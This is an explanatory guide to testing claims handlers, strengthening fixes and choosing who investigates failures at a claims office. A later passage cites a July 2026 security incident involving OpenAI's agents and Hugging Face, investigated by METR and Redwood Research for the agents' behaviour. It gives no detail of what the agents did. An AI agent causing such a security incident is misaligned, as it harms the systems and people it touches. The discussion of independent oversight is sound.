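If the handlers' true accuracy is 95%, they have about a 95% chance of reaching the pass mark of 36 out of 40. At 80%, the chance is about 8%, so the test separates these two levels well. At 90%, they would pass only about 63% of the time, so one failure would not prove much. The office should also look at each handler's 20 claims separately, because the pair would still pass if one handler got all 20 right and the other got only 16.

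A 90% pass mark keeps the office within its impact tolerance only if the second person who checks manual payments catches at least four in five errors, so the office should test that person too.

Training alone is often a weak remedy. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* graded the recommendations from 300 investigations against criteria from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Only 6% of the classifications were strong and 43% were weak, and the most common weak type was training and education. The grades reflect how well each type of action is expected to work, not measured results. Still, a monthly session can lapse after one busy month if nobody keeps organising it.

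Hiding the agent's figure on one claim in twenty would be a more reliable fix, because handlers would get practice even if the training manager forgot. Reviewers should check that such proposals reach the final plan. In *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, most of the strong proposals from staff became weaker actions or vague statements, or led to no recorded action.

The office should mark the fix as complete only after the repeat test. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012) recommended the same for national exercises, with fixes validated in a later exercise or a real event. The claims office therefore needs another switch-off drill after the 40 claims, because pricing a claim correctly in a quiet room does not show that the team can settle 12 in a morning.

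### Who should lead

The team leader or the team itself can run the immediate debrief, as long as they have the timings and forms in front of them. The written report needs an author whose own decisions are not under review, for the same reason that a tabletop exercise needs separate evaluators. In a small firm, the finance manager could write it, with a handler from another team to explain the work.

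An insider investigating a serious incident has better access than an outsider, but also more reason to protect someone. The reports on a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, illustrate the difference. OpenAI published its own technical report, and its staff already knew the systems and could presumably go back to the records and their colleagues when new questions came up.

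The outside investigators had less time. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the web version of the same report. The report covers events from 26 June to 13 July and concentrates on how the agents behaved.

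OpenAI could also redact the outside investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This disclosure is useful and other reviews could copy it, but it can't cover records the investigators never knew existed. In six days, they could question the company's account and add to it, but probably not replace it.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigation. The claims office could do this on a smaller scale. Its own staff would investigate most failures, and an outsider would review any that breached the impact tolerance or that managers had known about and not reported.

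The office should agree on terms with the outsider before it needs her. She should be able to choose which claims to examine, read the raw logs, speak to handlers without their manager, and list anything the office withheld. But neither she nor the office can inspect a rented model or the provider's internal logs. The office's contract with the provider should therefore require the provider to preserve its records after an incident, identify the model version that was running, and answer written questions by a set date.
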